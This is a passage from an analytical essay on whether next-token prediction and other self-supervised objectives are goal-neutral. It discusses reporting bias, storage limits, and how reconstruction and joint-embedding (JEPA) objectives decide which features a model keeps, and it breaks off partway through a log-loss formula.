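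In the particular models tested, corpus frequencies sway the answer when a model is unsure and matter much less once it can do the task reliably. McCoy and colleagues suggest that letting a model run code could eliminate the effect on tasks like these, since a program that shifts letters by 12 works equally well on any message.

Reinforcement learning may still depend on what pretraining covered. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used artificial reasoning problems to control what a model was trained on at each stage. Reinforcement learning reliably extended a skill to new contexts if pretraining had included a small but sufficient amount of exposure to them. The gains disappeared when the problems were too different from anything in pretraining. An explicit goal added later can therefore strengthen a skill that was rare in the corpus,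 but it seems to need some relevant pretraining to build on.

### Rare cases that share a mechanism

Defenders of goal-neutrality can object that frequency times bits is easy to misapply, because the relevant frequency is how often a mechanism helps predict text across all cases, not how often any one case occurs. The sum 2,534 + 7,261 may appear nowhere in a corpus, but there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, and a model that has learned to add saves bits on every such sum that does appear, however rare. Michaud and colleagues make the same point about sums, noting that memorising answers becomes very inefficient as the numbers grow.

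The reply doesn't apply to isolated facts. Nothing else in the corpus helps a model infer the year a particular village built its bridge, and a model often can't infer the right dose of one drug from the doses of others.

It also assumes that training finds the shared mechanism. Minniti and colleagues built artificial tasks in which a "child" problem could use the answer to a "parent" problem. They kept the rules fixed and varied only how often each kind of problem came up. When child problems were about as common as parent problems, the network learned the parents first, which is consistent with using their answers to solve the children. When child problems were five times as common, it mostly learned the children first, apparently by direct shortcuts. Frequency therefore seems to have affected how the network solved the problems as well as which it solved.

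### What storage costs

A more basic objection is that the loss rewards learning even very rare facts. Suppose a fact occurs 1,000 times in a trillion tokens and knowing it saves 10 bits each time, or 10,000 bits in total. If storing the fact takes 100 bits, it saves 100 times as many bits as it uses, and it would break even at ten occurrences. Minimising the combined size of the model and the compressed corpus would therefore mean including it. So loss and frequency alone can't explain why a model lacks such a fact.

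Capacity also matters, because log loss does not penalize storage but a model has a fixed size. If a model with 100 billion parameters could devote one bit of each to facts of this kind, it could hold a billion of them at 100 bits each. After that, learning another fact means giving up something else, and minimizing average loss favours keeping whichever reduces the loss more per bit of storage. A larger model can also store facts that reduce the loss less.

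The other part is optimisation. Training adjusts the parameters a little at a time rather than searching for the best possible use of them, and a fact that occurs once in a billion tokens rarely contributes to an adjustment. Liu and colleagues showed how much the method can matter by training toy networks with the same data, loss and width, and changing only the weight decay, a setting that shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. With strong weight decay, a network represented roughly as many features as it had dimensions, but with weak or negative weight decay it represented nearly all the features.

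The number-word experiment by Minniti and colleagues is another example. A network trained on 300 numbers was right 84.9% of the time on a balanced test, but only 61.7% of the time on numbers with zeros in the middle, such as 3,002. An identical network trained with an extra target based on the steps of a correct program scored 94.7% on the balanced test and 89.0% on the numbers with middle zeros, without using the program during the test. The first network had the capacity to learn the rule, but log loss on those 300 examples hadn't led it to do so.

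These replies weaken the claim that the loss alone decides what a model omits, but they leave the ranking of regularities in place. Capacity and optimisation determine how far down the ranking a model gets, while frequency still determines much of the order. A critic of neutrality needs only such a ranking, but any learner that can't learn everything must favour some regularities over others, so the existence of a ranking doesn't count against next-token prediction in particular. The criticism has force when the regularities most useful for predicting the corpus differ from the ones a user needs, as they do for a patient reading about a rare drug.

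More capacity and better optimisation can shrink that difference, but only for regularities that leave some trace in the text.

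## Human authors as a filter on what text contains

A regularity in the world leaves a trace in a training corpus only if somebody notices it, somebody thinks it worth writing down, and a developer keeps the document. Next-token prediction can teach a model only about regularities that pass these three filters.

Because of these filters, even a perfect predictor of text can be wrong about the world. Suppose it rains on 10% of days in the desert town, and the only person there who keeps a weather diary writes on every rainy day but on only one dry day in 20. Rain then appears in about 69% of the entries. A model that gives rain a 69% chance in each new entry has no excess loss on that word, but as a daily forecast for the town, 69% is almost seven times too high.

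If the diarist dates the entries, a reader who realised that the diarist mostly writes when it rains could infer from the gaps between them that most days are dry. But a predictor can get the dates right just by learning how long the gaps usually are. Training rewards inferring the dry days only if doing so helps predict some other text, such as a remark that there was nothing to report for a fortnight.

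### Reporting bias

Reporting bias is the gap between how often something happens and how often people write about it. Gordon and Van Durme measured it in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, using phrase counts from about a trillion words of web text collected around 2006. "Murdered" occurred 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "hugged" 610,000 times. Writers said that somebody "was late" 15 times as often as "was on time", and "won the race" was six times as common as "lost the race", although most races have more losers than winners.

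For road and air accidents, they could compare the counts with official US figures for 2006. The last column of the table gives the ratio.

| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Aeroplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The mentions include crashes in other years and countries, so the last column is useful only for comparing vehicles. By that measure, a plane crash gets about 18,000 times as much text as a car crash.

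Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons for the bias. People try to be informative, so they leave out what a reader already knows or can infer, such as that a man has two legs. People also write about what interests them, so a report on a forest fire gives the number of houses destroyed but probably not the number of chipmunks killed. Some knowledge hardly ever appears in writing because everyone learned it by handling things before they could talk, such as that solid objects keep their shape and that nobody can grab something out of reach. Adults rarely notice that they know these things.

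Treating a corpus as a sample of the world can therefore lead to serious errors. Cyc, a large database of common-sense knowledge, once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because everyone in its records from that time was.

A next-token predictor does more than count phrases, and text often implies obvious facts without stating them. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people normally have two legs, and that "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" makes sense only if dropped glasses often break. A model that knows dropped glasses often break can better predict the end of the second sentence. Log loss therefore somewhat favors learning facts that nobody states, as long as other sentences depend on them.

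### The colour of a banana

Colours are a convenient test of whether models can learn facts despite reporting bias. *The World of an Octopus* (Paik et al., 2021) compared people's ratings of how often 521 common objects appear in each of 11 colours with how often books mention those colours together with the objects. Writers gave a colour in 5.6% of mentions of things that have one typical colour, such as carrots, and in 20.3% of mentions of things that can be any colour, such as shirts. "Green banana" was more than four times as common as "yellow banana".

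The colour that books most often put in front of an object was correct for 44% of the single-colour objects. The text-only language models of the time, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, got between 34% and 43% right. Their answers followed the distorted colours in text more closely than the colours people perceive. Models also trained on images did better but still showed some of the bias.

An earlier study, *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi, 2020), found more mixed results. Models were better than raw text counts at estimating how plausible common but rarely mentioned actions are, but they overestimated the plausibility of very rare ones.

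The colour problem mostly disappeared in much larger models. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, gave models the same questions after five worked examples. On single-colour objects, the largest versions of GPT-3 and Google's PaLM scored 82.3% and 80.8%, while the smallest GPT-3 scored 19.7%. Above about 100 billion parameters, the models' answers agreed more with people's judgments than with the word counts.

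Without the examples, the largest GPT-3 fell to 71.2% and the largest PaLM to 53.0%, so part of the difficulty was working out what kind of text the question belonged to. "Green" is a good prediction in a cookery book discussing unripe bananas, but not in a list of typical colours. The counts came from books, which may not match the models' training data, and covered only colours written directly before an object, so the models may have learned some answers from longer passages that state them.

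The colour results support the case for prediction, because scale helped models recover a fact that writers tend to leave out. But colour is an easy test, because people can see it, have words for it, and mention it often enough for a large model to infer an object's typical colour.

### Bodily experience

Text may contain much less information about what it is like to have a body. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared models' ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings from thousands of people in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, published in Nature Human Behaviour. Some questions were about general qualities, such as how exciting a word is. Others were about the senses and movement, such as how much a person experiences a flower by smelling it or through actions of the torso.

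Xu and colleagues tested whether a model's ratings resembled an individual person's as closely as two people's ratings resembled each other. GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which were trained only on text, met this standard in 6 of 14 comparisons on general qualities and in none of 22 on the senses and movement. GPT-4, which like Gemini was trained on text and images, met it on all seven general qualities, four of the six senses and two of the five kinds of movement.

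GPT-4, which was trained on images, was a closer match than GPT-3.5 on qualities related to vision, but the models also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much the images contributed. The match did decline steadily from general qualities to movement, as one would expect from the filters. People write a lot about how exciting things are, less about how things smell, and almost nothing about how they move their torsos.

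*Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025) found a related weakness with metaphors. The models' ratings of how easily a metaphor brings an image to mind matched people's ratings poorly, and the errors were larger for the most vivid metaphors.

These studies show how models answer when researchers ask for a rating, but they don't settle whether the knowledge is missing or the question fails to draw it out. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings of words. They then measured how closely the model's ratings matched people's on which words have similar sensory and motor profiles. The match rose from 0.192 to 0.724, where 1 is perfect.

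Another version of the model was trained only on Dutch sensory ratings. Its match with human ratings of English words rose to 0.577. For movement alone, the match rose from 0.105 to 0.345, although the training data included no movement ratings. This suggests that pretraining had already related sensory knowledge to movement, and that training on the ratings taught the model to use this knowledge. The gain depended on the format, since training hardly improved the model's ratings when the same kind of knowledge was presented as questions and answers. GPT-4o-mini also accepts images, so the experiment can't show how much of this knowledge came from text.

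Evidence from newer models also shows a difference between what a model can report and what it brings up unprompted. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, two tasks about abstract ideas such as justice.

| Task | Best model's correlation with people | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| List whatever comes to mind for a word | 0.37 | 0.97 |
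| Rate words on 14 named qualities, such as emotion | 0.76 | 0.89 |

The ceiling is roughly how well one group of people would match another. When listing freely, the models produced too many word associations and too few emotions and inner states. Larger models did no better at listing, but they came closer to people when rating. A second listing experiment with different words gave much the same result, and the best models scored 0.33 against a ceiling of 0.91. Chlapanis and colleagues also found features inside some of the models that corresponded to social or sensory content, and strengthening these features made the models list more properties of that kind.

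In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) gave models trained only on text a short instruction to "see" or "hear" what a passage described. The instruction moved the models' representations closer to those of separate networks that process images or sound. Text evidently contains more information from its writers' perceptions than the models use by default.

So the gap in bodily knowledge is partly a failure to use what the model has learned. This supports the defenders of prediction on one point, since the knowledge does pass through the human filters in some form. But a user who doesn't know which question to ask still gets the model's default answer. Training after pretraining also shapes those defaults, so the listing experiments can't show how much of the gap comes from pretraining.

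### What developers collect and keep

Developers decide which documents a model is trained on, and sometimes which documents people write. Writers also leave things out, which is easy to see in captions because anyone can compare a caption with its picture. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues note in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) that someone who posts a picture of a crowd is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to count the people and describe where they are standing.

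One study searched LAION-2B, a collection of roughly two billion web captions, for words that express position, time, number or negation, and checked samples by hand because "right of" also matches "right of way". Only about 0.1% of captions actually expressed a position and about 0.1% a negation, while the word "black" alone appeared in 3.2%. Even 0.1% is about two million captions, so a model trained on the full collection gets plenty of examples, but they are a tiny part of what it has to predict.

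Kamath and colleagues then tested models that combine images and text on these four skills. The open models scored an average of 54 percentage points below people. Extrapolating from models of different sizes, they estimated that one of the models, CLIP, would need an impractical amount of data or number of parameters to match people.

This looks like the opposite of the colour result, and they suggest a reason. Black looks much the same on shoes and on a horse, so a model can combine what it learns from many objects. But "before a game" looks nothing like "before an exam", so examples of one don't help much with the other. A skill that writers rarely mention is therefore easier to learn if its cases share a mechanism, as those of addition do.

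The evidence is limited as a test of next-token prediction. The models date from 2022 to 2024, and some, including CLIP, learn by matching pictures to captions instead of predicting tokens. But the finding about how instructions affect what annotators write doesn't depend on the objective. Given the same pictures, annotators wrote two to three times as many statements about number and position under newer instructions as under older ones. Kamath and colleagues wrote further instructions that also drew out statements about time and negation. Both the newer instructions and theirs drew out details that the people who wrote them had decided mattered, and models improved after training on the statements Kamath and colleagues collected.

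When a developer deletes text from the training data, how much a model loses should depend on what the remaining text implies. If every arithmetic textbook were deleted, a model could still learn to add from receipts and accounts, but it could not learn an isolated fact after losing the only page that states it.

A training cut-off date excludes all later text. In 1800 William Herschel discovered infrared light by placing thermometers beyond the red end of a prism's spectrum. Earlier books describe both prisms and thermometers, so a capable model trained only on text from before 1800 might think of the experiment. But it couldn't read the result, and knowing the result would hardly help it predict text written before anyone had heard of infrared light. Wentworth's claim that capable minds eventually acquire such concepts depends on those minds being able to make observations.

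### Records of the pixel game

The game from *Abstractions are not Natural* can be used to calculate how authors shape what a predictor learns. Player A wants the top half of a 6-by-6 board black and the bottom half white. Player B wants the outer rim white and the middle black. Harwood's version has no predictor, so suppose that both players keep written records for one to learn from. Each record lists the squares row by row, with each square's starting colour followed by "flipped" or "left".

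The starting colours are random, so every predictor loses 36 bits per game on them. Only the players' choices are predictable.

| Records in the corpus | What the predictor needs to know | Lowest loss on the choices, per game |
|---|---|---|
| A's only | Top and bottom halves | 0 |
| B's only | Rim and middle | 0 |
| Half A's, half B's | Both divisions, and who is playing | 1 bit |

In the mixed corpus, the only bit a predictor must lose is on the top left square, where A wants black and B wants white. That choice reveals the player, and a good predictor then gets all the remaining choices right. A predictor that knew both divisions but didn't work out who was playing would lose 1 bit on each of the 18 squares where the players disagree. A model saves bits in the same way when it guesses who wrote a document.

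The board, rules and loss function are the same in all three rows. The players' goals influence the predictor through the records.

Frequency then determines how strongly training favours each division. Suppose a predictor knows only the top and bottom halves and doesn't track who is playing. If half the games are B's, it loses about 29 bits per game, and learning the rest would save 28 of them. If only one game in 100 is B's, learning the rest would save about 1.6 bits per game. If a developer discards B's records for poor spelling, learning the rest would save nothing.

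Neither player cares about the division between the left and right halves of the board. The records contain the colour of every square on the left, so anyone could use them to study that half. But the division doesn't help predict either player's choices, so learning it wouldn't reduce a model's training loss.

A model trained on A's records learns something true about A, and the players are part of the world that produced the text. A defender of prediction would therefore say that the model has succeeded. But someone who wants a model of the board for their own purposes gets A's way of dividing it. The defender needs a reason to think that real text is less like the records of one player.

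### Instruments, many authors and borrowed concepts

One reason is that people write down many things that nobody finds especially interesting. A rain gauge in the desert town would read zero on every dry day, and a published table of its readings would correct the impression the diary gives. Similarly, the web text behind Gordon and Van Durme's crash figures mentions each plane crash very often, but it also contains official statistics showing that cars crash far more. A model trained on both kinds of text can answer correctly if the question makes it draw on the statistics.

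Instrument readings depend less on what people find worth saying, but someone still had to choose where to put the gauge and what it should measure. Tables of readings also appear in the corpus much less often than the stories they correct, so they have correspondingly little weight in the loss.

Another reason is that a corpus has millions of authors. Gordon and Van Durme expect reporting bias to vary by genre, since sports pages cover different events from celebrity magazines. In the pixel game, each additional player with a different goal makes it useful for the predictor to learn another division of the board. With enough players, it would be useful to learn every division that anyone might ask about.

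Adding text from more people can supply what some notice and others miss, but not what everybody leaves out. Kamath and colleagues tested a version of this by adding captions translated into English from other languages. These captions didn't improve the models' performance on the four skills tested, so speakers of other languages seem to leave out much the same things when they describe a picture.

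A third defence is that, although a text predictor takes its concepts from people, these are good concepts to take. People have spent thousands of years finding out which distinctions help them deal with the world. One commenter on Harwood's essay contrasted distance, which every culture has some way of measuring, with the metre, a convention; other cultures used yards or cubits instead. If human concepts are mostly like distance, a model that learns them from text avoids much of the work of finding useful distinctions.

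But a text predictor learns both kinds, and the loss doesn't distinguish between them. Resnik (2024) illustrates this in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* with three statements about nurses: a nurse works in healthcare, a nurse probably wears blue at work, and a nurse probably wears a dress on formal occasions. The first is part of what the word means. The second and third happen to be true at present, but acting on the third would often be wrong, for instance if it led someone to assume that a woman at a party is likelier to be a nurse than a man is. Resnik argues that models have no basis for telling the three apart, because all of them are patterns in text.

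"No basis" seems too strong, because people would question "a nurse who has never worked in healthcare" but not "a nurse who wears green", and such reactions also appear in text. Resnik accepts that a model can describe the difference when asked. A more defensible claim is that the loss rewards learning the third pattern as well as the first, just as it rewards expecting "he" after "The professor said that".

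Text also contains its authors' mistakes. Gordon and Van Durme used a program to extract claims from text, and it produced 327 instances of the claim that the Earth may go round the Sun and 126 of the claim that the Sun may go round the Earth. Some of the 126 may have come from fiction, or from sentences that denied the claim. A good predictor has to learn which claim is true and also when writers make the false one, which is a fact about people.

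### Data that nobody wrote

Models trained on measurements can help distinguish useful concepts from merely human ones. A weather model learns from temperatures, pressures and wind speeds, which instruments record whether or not anything interesting is happening. The data contain no labels for storms or cold fronts. If the model learned to represent fronts anyway, that would be evidence that the weather itself makes the concept useful. A text predictor that represents fronts would provide weaker evidence, because it may only have learned how forecasters talk.

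Weather data have filters too. Measurements are sparser over oceans than over rich countries, and a developer who trains on squared error has to decide how many degrees of temperature error count as much as one metre per second of wind speed error. That choice affects what a model of limited capacity learns well.

Protein sequences are closer than text to data without any human purpose, because evolution produced them. A model can learn to predict the next amino acid in a sequence just as a language model predicts the next token. But biologists choose which organisms to sequence, and they have favoured those that cause disease or are easy to keep in a laboratory. Natural selection also filters the data. A mutation that kills every embryo carrying it will rarely appear in a database, even if it arises often. The training data therefore contain mostly proteins that work and few examples of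 the many ways proteins can fail, even though no author chose to leave the failures out.

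## Predicting representations instead of inputs: which details each objective discards

Critics who call the loss an implicit goal complain that it makes a model leave out things people need. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University and the company AMI Labs, thinks by contrast that most prediction objectives make a model learn too much detail, and that a good world model should leave out the details it can't predict. If he is right, developers should look for an objective that discards the right things rather than a neutral one.

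### LeCun's case against predicting every detail

A reconstruction objective, which LeCun calls generative prediction, trains a model to predict the missing part of the input itself, such as pixels or tokens. Suppose a video shows a pen balanced on its tip, and someone lets go. The pen will fall, but nobody can say in which direction. A model trained to predict the next frame with a squared-error penalty on every pixel does best by averaging over all the directions, which produces a blur that matches none of them. In his lecture *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), LeCun points to blurred predictions of this kind from experiments in 2016.

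In *AI for the Real World*, an interview with anneliesgamble, he made the general point that training a system to predict every detail asks it to do something impossible. In his alternative, the unpredictable details are "eliminated from the representation so that the prediction can be reliable".

LeCun sees science as working the same way. Scientists describe the world at different levels, from particles and molecules up to organisms and societies. Higher levels keep less detail but allow predictions further ahead. This is close to Wentworth's account of a gas, in which collisions destroy the details and leave pressure as the best guide to the future. On both accounts, the world determines which details a model should drop, because it determines what anyone can predict.

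Blurry predictions come from making a single guess, not from predicting the input. A next-token predictor can give two incompatible continuations a probability of 50% each instead of averaging them. LeCun accepts this, and writes in his slides that generative prediction "works great for text" and other sequences of symbols, but fails on images, video and sensor readings. A model can give a probability to every token in a vocabulary, but there are too many possible video frames to list.

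LeCun still thinks text is too narrow a source for human-level AI. By his estimate, a language model trains on about 90 trillion bytes of text, while about 110 trillion bytes reach a child's brain through the optic nerves in the first four years. Sutskever counted words instead and concluded that the network gets far more than a person does. LeCun's own argument also weakens his comparison. If a good model should discard most of what the eyes take in, the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much a child learns from them.

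### How a joint-embedding predictive architecture works

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It has two encoders, which are networks that turn an input into a list of numbers (its representation), and a third network that predicts one representation from the other. Dutta, Vyas and Roy (2026), in *From Alignment to Prediction*, set out the steps, which look like this for a photograph of a dog:

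1. The training program hides part of the photograph, such as the dog's back legs. The visible part is the context and the hidden part is the target.
2. The context encoder turns the visible part into a representation.
3. The target encoder turns the hidden part into another representation.
4. The predictor takes the context's representation and estimates the target's.
5. The loss is the distance between the estimate and the target's actual representation. Training adjusts the context encoder and the predictor to reduce it.

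In symbols, with *c* for the context and *t* for the target,

loss = ‖ predictor(context encoder(*c*)) − target encoder(*t*) ‖²

If the target encoder's representation includes the presence of a dog's legs but not the position of each hair, the loss doesn't penalize the predictor for failing to predict the hairs. A reconstruction objective does, because the hairs are part of the target and the model can't change the target.

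Because the network now computes its own targets, it can reduce the loss to zero by giving every photograph the same representation, without learning anything about the photographs. Researchers call this collapse. Next-token prediction can't collapse in this way, because the corpus fixes the tokens to be predicted.

LeCun groups the safeguards into two families. In distillation, the target encoder is not trained directly. Its parameters are a moving average of the context encoder's, so the targets change gradually. The image model I-JEPA and the video model V-JEPA use this method. It often works, but nothing in the loss itself prevents collapse.

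The other family adds a term to the loss that penalises uninformative representations. One version, VICReg, requires each number in the representation to vary across inputs and discourages different numbers from repeating the same information. Another, SIGReg, pushes the representations towards a bell-shaped distribution equally wide in every direction. Older contrastive methods have a similar effect because they push the representations of different inputs apart.

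Collapse is still a practical problem. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) trained text encoders with SIGReg. Three of 36 runs collapsed at the default penalty strength, as did the runs at every other strength they tried. Limiting the size of each training step prevented most of these failures.

The safeguards stop an encoder from discarding everything, but what it keeps depends on which two inputs the developer treats as "views" of the same thing.

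### One number of storage

A small example shows how much depends on the views. Suppose a hospital scanner produces two independent readings for each patient. One reflects the patient's illness and has a variance of 1. The other reflects how a technician set the scanner and has a variance of 9. The model can store only one number per scan.

A reconstruction objective trains the model to rebuild both readings from the stored number. Storing the illness loses the setting and gives an average squared error of 9, while storing the setting gives an error of 1, so the model stores the setting.

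A joint-embedding objective trains a model to compute nearly the same representation for two views. Suppose the representation is a single number, *a* × illness + *b* × setting, where illness and setting are uncorrelated and have variances 1 and 9. To prevent collapse, the number's variance is fixed at 1, so *a*² + 9*b*² = 1. If the two views are scans of one patient on different days, with the same illness but unrelated settings, the average squared difference between their numbers is 18*b*². This is zero when *b* is zero, so the model stores the illness and discards the setting.

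Now suppose the developer pairs scans of different patients who used the scanner on the same morning. The setting is the same and the illnesses are unrelated, so the average squared difference is 2*a*², and the model stores the setting.

| Objective | Loss if the model stores the illness | Loss if it stores the setting |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 9 | 1 |
| Joint embedding, same patient in both views | 0 | 2 |
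| Joint embedding, same setting in both views | 2 | 0 |

The reconstruction result depends on units. If the hospital records the setting in units ten times as large, its variance falls from 9 to 0.09, and the model stores the illness instead. The joint-embedding results don't change, because the variance constraint rescales whatever the model stores. A weather model trained on squared error has the same weakness as the reconstruction model.

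Next-token prediction differs from both objectives because the model has to predict what comes next instead of rebuilding what it has already seen. Suppose the patient comes back for a second scan, and the model has to predict the new readings from its one stored number. If a technician resets the scanner at random between visits, the old setting doesn't help predict the new readings, so the model should store the illness. If the scanner keeps its setting, the model should store the setting, because that removes 9 units of error while storing the illness removes only 1.

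A predictor of this kind therefore drops noise that doesn't last, although LeCun describes generative models as having to predict every detail. It keeps any variation that persists, whether or not it matters to the patient. In text, an author's style is the counterpart of a scanner setting that stays the same, since it helps to predict every sentence of a document.

### When each objective finds the signal

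Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, worked out exact solutions for linear versions of both objectives. Developers usually make views by distorting one input at random, for instance by cropping a photograph or changing its colours. Let *v* be the natural variance of a feature, and *d* the variance that the distortions add to it. When the features don't interact, the solutions reduce to two rankings:

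- Reconstruction keeps the features with the largest *v*² / (*v* + *d*).
- Joint embedding keeps the features with the largest *v* / (*v* + *d*).

The joint-embedding score is a ratio that equals 1 for a feature the distortions leave unchanged, even if its variance is small, and is close to zero for a feature they scramble, even if its variance is large. The reconstruction score is this ratio multiplied by the feature's variance, so it favors high-variance features unless the distortions scramble them enough to offset that advantage.

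Suppose distorting a scan adds 0.1 to the variance of the illness reading. The table shows how much variance the distortions must add to the setting before each objective favors the illness.

| Natural variance of the setting | Needed for joint embedding | Needed for reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | More than 0.9 | More than 80.1 |
| 0.25 | More than 0.025 | None |

When the irrelevant variation is large, joint embedding needs much less help from the distortions than reconstruction does. When it is small, reconstruction needs none, because the illness is already the bigger feature, whereas joint embedding will keep even a tiny irrelevant feature if the distortions don't disturb it. With one relevant feature, the advantage switches from one method to the other where the natural variances of the relevant and irrelevant features are equal. Van Assel and colleagues therefore recommend reconstruction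 when irrelevant variation is weak and little is known about which distortions to use, and joint embedding when irrelevant variation is strong, as they think it usually is in real data, or when good distortions are available.

Van Assel and colleagues prove that, for both objectives, even unlimited data doesn't make up for distortions that fall short of these thresholds. In supervised learning, where people label the examples, enough data does make up for them. A model that sees many scans labelled "ill" with all sorts of settings will eventually learn that the setting is irrelevant, whatever the distortions. Without labels, the model only gets more evidence that the setting varies more than the illness does.

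This result matters for the claim that scale makes an objective neutral. More text can teach a language model about deserts if the corpus mentions them, but in this setting more data doesn't change the ranking of features. Only more storage, different units or different views would change which features the model keeps. The theorem covers linear models and squared error, so it doesn't apply directly to next-token prediction, where frequency and bits saved take the place of variance.

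Van Assel and colleagues acknowledge that joint embedding methods based on distortions require knowing in advance what is uninformative, whereas supervised learning requires knowing what is informative. They argue that the first kind of knowledge is more widely useful. For example, recognising, counting and outlining objects all tolerate small changes in colour or brightness. That is a fair point, but deciding which details don't matter still implies a purpose, though a less specific one.

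### Reconstruction and joint embedding on corrupted images

Van Assel and colleagues tested whether the theory holds for deep networks by comparing one reconstruction method, MAE, with two joint-embedding methods, DINO and BYOL. MAE hides patches of an image and predicts their pixels. The researchers kept each network fixed and trained a linear classifier on its representations to recognise 100 kinds of object. They then increased the corruption of the images from level 1 to level 5.

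| Method | Pixelated images | Random noise | Zoom blur | Average relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 64.9% → 46.8% | 61.6% → 44.8% | 64.1% → 51.3% | 25.1% |
| BYOL | 66.7% → 58.7% | 67.2% → 56.4% | 70.1% → 63.8% | 12.4% |
| DINO | 68.7% → 60.2% | 67.6% → 59.0% | 69.4% → 64.9% | 10.5% |

The reconstruction method lost about twice as much accuracy, as the theory predicts for strong irrelevant variation. The comparison is imperfect because BYOL used a different type of network from the other two, and the methods differ in more than their targets. The test also suits joint embedding, because noise and blur are irrelevant to naming the object in a picture. Measuring the blur would require a different test.

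Dutta and colleagues found a similar pattern in a small experiment. When they covered part of an image, its representation stayed more similar to the original in I-JEPA (0.79) and BYOL (0.75) than in MAE (0.55).

### Intuitive physics in video models

Video is a better test of LeCun's claim, because a world model should know how things move. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) borrowed a method from infant research. Psychologists show a baby two nearly identical scenes, one possible and one impossible, and check whether the baby looks longer at the impossible one. In one pair, a ball rolls behind a screen and either comes out or vanishes.

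The researchers gave such pairs to V-JEPA, which had learned by predicting the representations of hidden parts of ordinary videos. For each video, the model predicted the representation of the coming frames, and the researchers measured how far this prediction was from the representation of the actual frames. They counted the model as right if the gap was larger for the impossible video, so guessing would score 50%.

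V-JEPA scored 98% on one set of videos, 66% on another and 62% on a third. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks, as did two large models that combine text and video, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro. A version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of distinct video, repeated many times, still scored over 70% on every property tested in the first set.

These comparisons favour predicting representations, but they involve only a few models. VideoMAEv2 was trained on different data, and the text models had to say which video was impossible instead of having their prediction errors measured. For every method, the researchers chose the video length that gave the best score on each property, so the figures are best cases. They say the results don't rule out learning physics by predicting pixels.

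V-JEPA's successes and failures are just as informative. The researchers compared five trained copies of a smaller V-JEPA with 20 untrained networks.

| Property | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Objects still exist when hidden | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| Objects keep their shape | 83.7% | 51.7% |
| Unsupported objects fall | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| Gravity | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| Inertia | 62.0% | 54.3% |
| Colour constancy, solidity, collision | No significant gain | |

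Solidity and collision both involve objects interacting. Garrido and colleagues suggest that interactions may be too rare in the training videos for the model to learn them as well as more frequent events. They also mention the model's short clips and its inability to act on objects. If rarity is the reason, joint embedding, like next-token prediction, learns frequent signals better than rare ones. The developer chooses what counts as noise, but which signals come up often enough to learn still depends on the data.

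The failure on colour may have a simpler cause, which the experiment doesn't test. If the target encoder discards an object's colour, a change of colour can't increase the prediction error, so the model can't detect it.

The training set-up also affected some tasks more than others. Hiding random pixels instead of large blocks lowered accuracy on the physics test by only about 5 points, but such a change had earlier lowered accuracy on video classification by about 20 points. The objective is not goal-neutral in the sense that a choice of what to hide can be nearly harmless for one later use and hurt another.

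LeCun's lecture presents a successor, V-JEPA 2, which was trained on a million hours of video and which robots have used for planning. The opinion paper *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) raises the possibility that more video won't be enough and that a learner also needs other kinds of experience.

### What generative video models get right first

Video generators must produce every detail, so they are the natural place to look for the fault LeCun describes. According to the survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), generators faced with a new scene tend to imitate the closest training example, giving priority to colour, then size, velocity and shape. A model trained on red balls and blue cubes might therefore turn a red cube into a ball.

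A loss over pixels would reward roughly this order, since changing an object's colour alters all its pixels, while rounding its corners alters a few. Shape matters more than colour for predicting whether an object will roll. But the pixel-loss explanation is inferred from the order, and many generators work on compressed video instead of raw pixels.

More recent tests find that video generators still make basic mistakes about motion. *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear* (2025) reports that objects fall as if gravity were weaker than on Earth. *PhysicsMind* (2026) tested seven generators and found almost no reliable control over an object's centre of mass. They did relatively better on inertia, though some videos showed smooth-looking motion with velocity changing in the wrong direction. The failures in *Principia* (2026) include a pendulum that hovers in mid-air and a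 spring that pushes two blocks of different masses equally far. One generated video correctly showed a solid cylinder rolling down ahead of a hollow one.

Realistic pictures evidently don't guarantee realistic physics, but the evidence doesn't establish that joint embedding would do better at the same tasks. V-JEPA doesn't produce videos, so it can't be given the same test, and choosing the impossible video from a pair is easier than producing a correct one. The survey lists collisions between solid objects among the things generators get wrong, and V-JEPA showed no significant gain on collisions either. Both kinds of model may need more examples of objects interacting, whichever objective they use.

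### Does the argument apply to text?

Text lacks most of the detail that LeCun wants models to ignore. Someone who writes "the pen fell over" leaves out the direction, the lighting and the grain of the table. Writers discard these details before training begins, and reporting bias creates gaps in what they record.

Some irrelevant variation remains, such as whether a writer chose "big" or "large". Balestriero and LeCun argue that next-token prediction holds on to this variation, and they do so by showing that it is itself a kind of joint embedding. A language model turns the text so far into a vector *h*, and has a vector *w* for every token. Its log loss on the next token *y* is

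log loss = −(*h* · *w*ᵧ) + log Σ exp(*h* · *w*)

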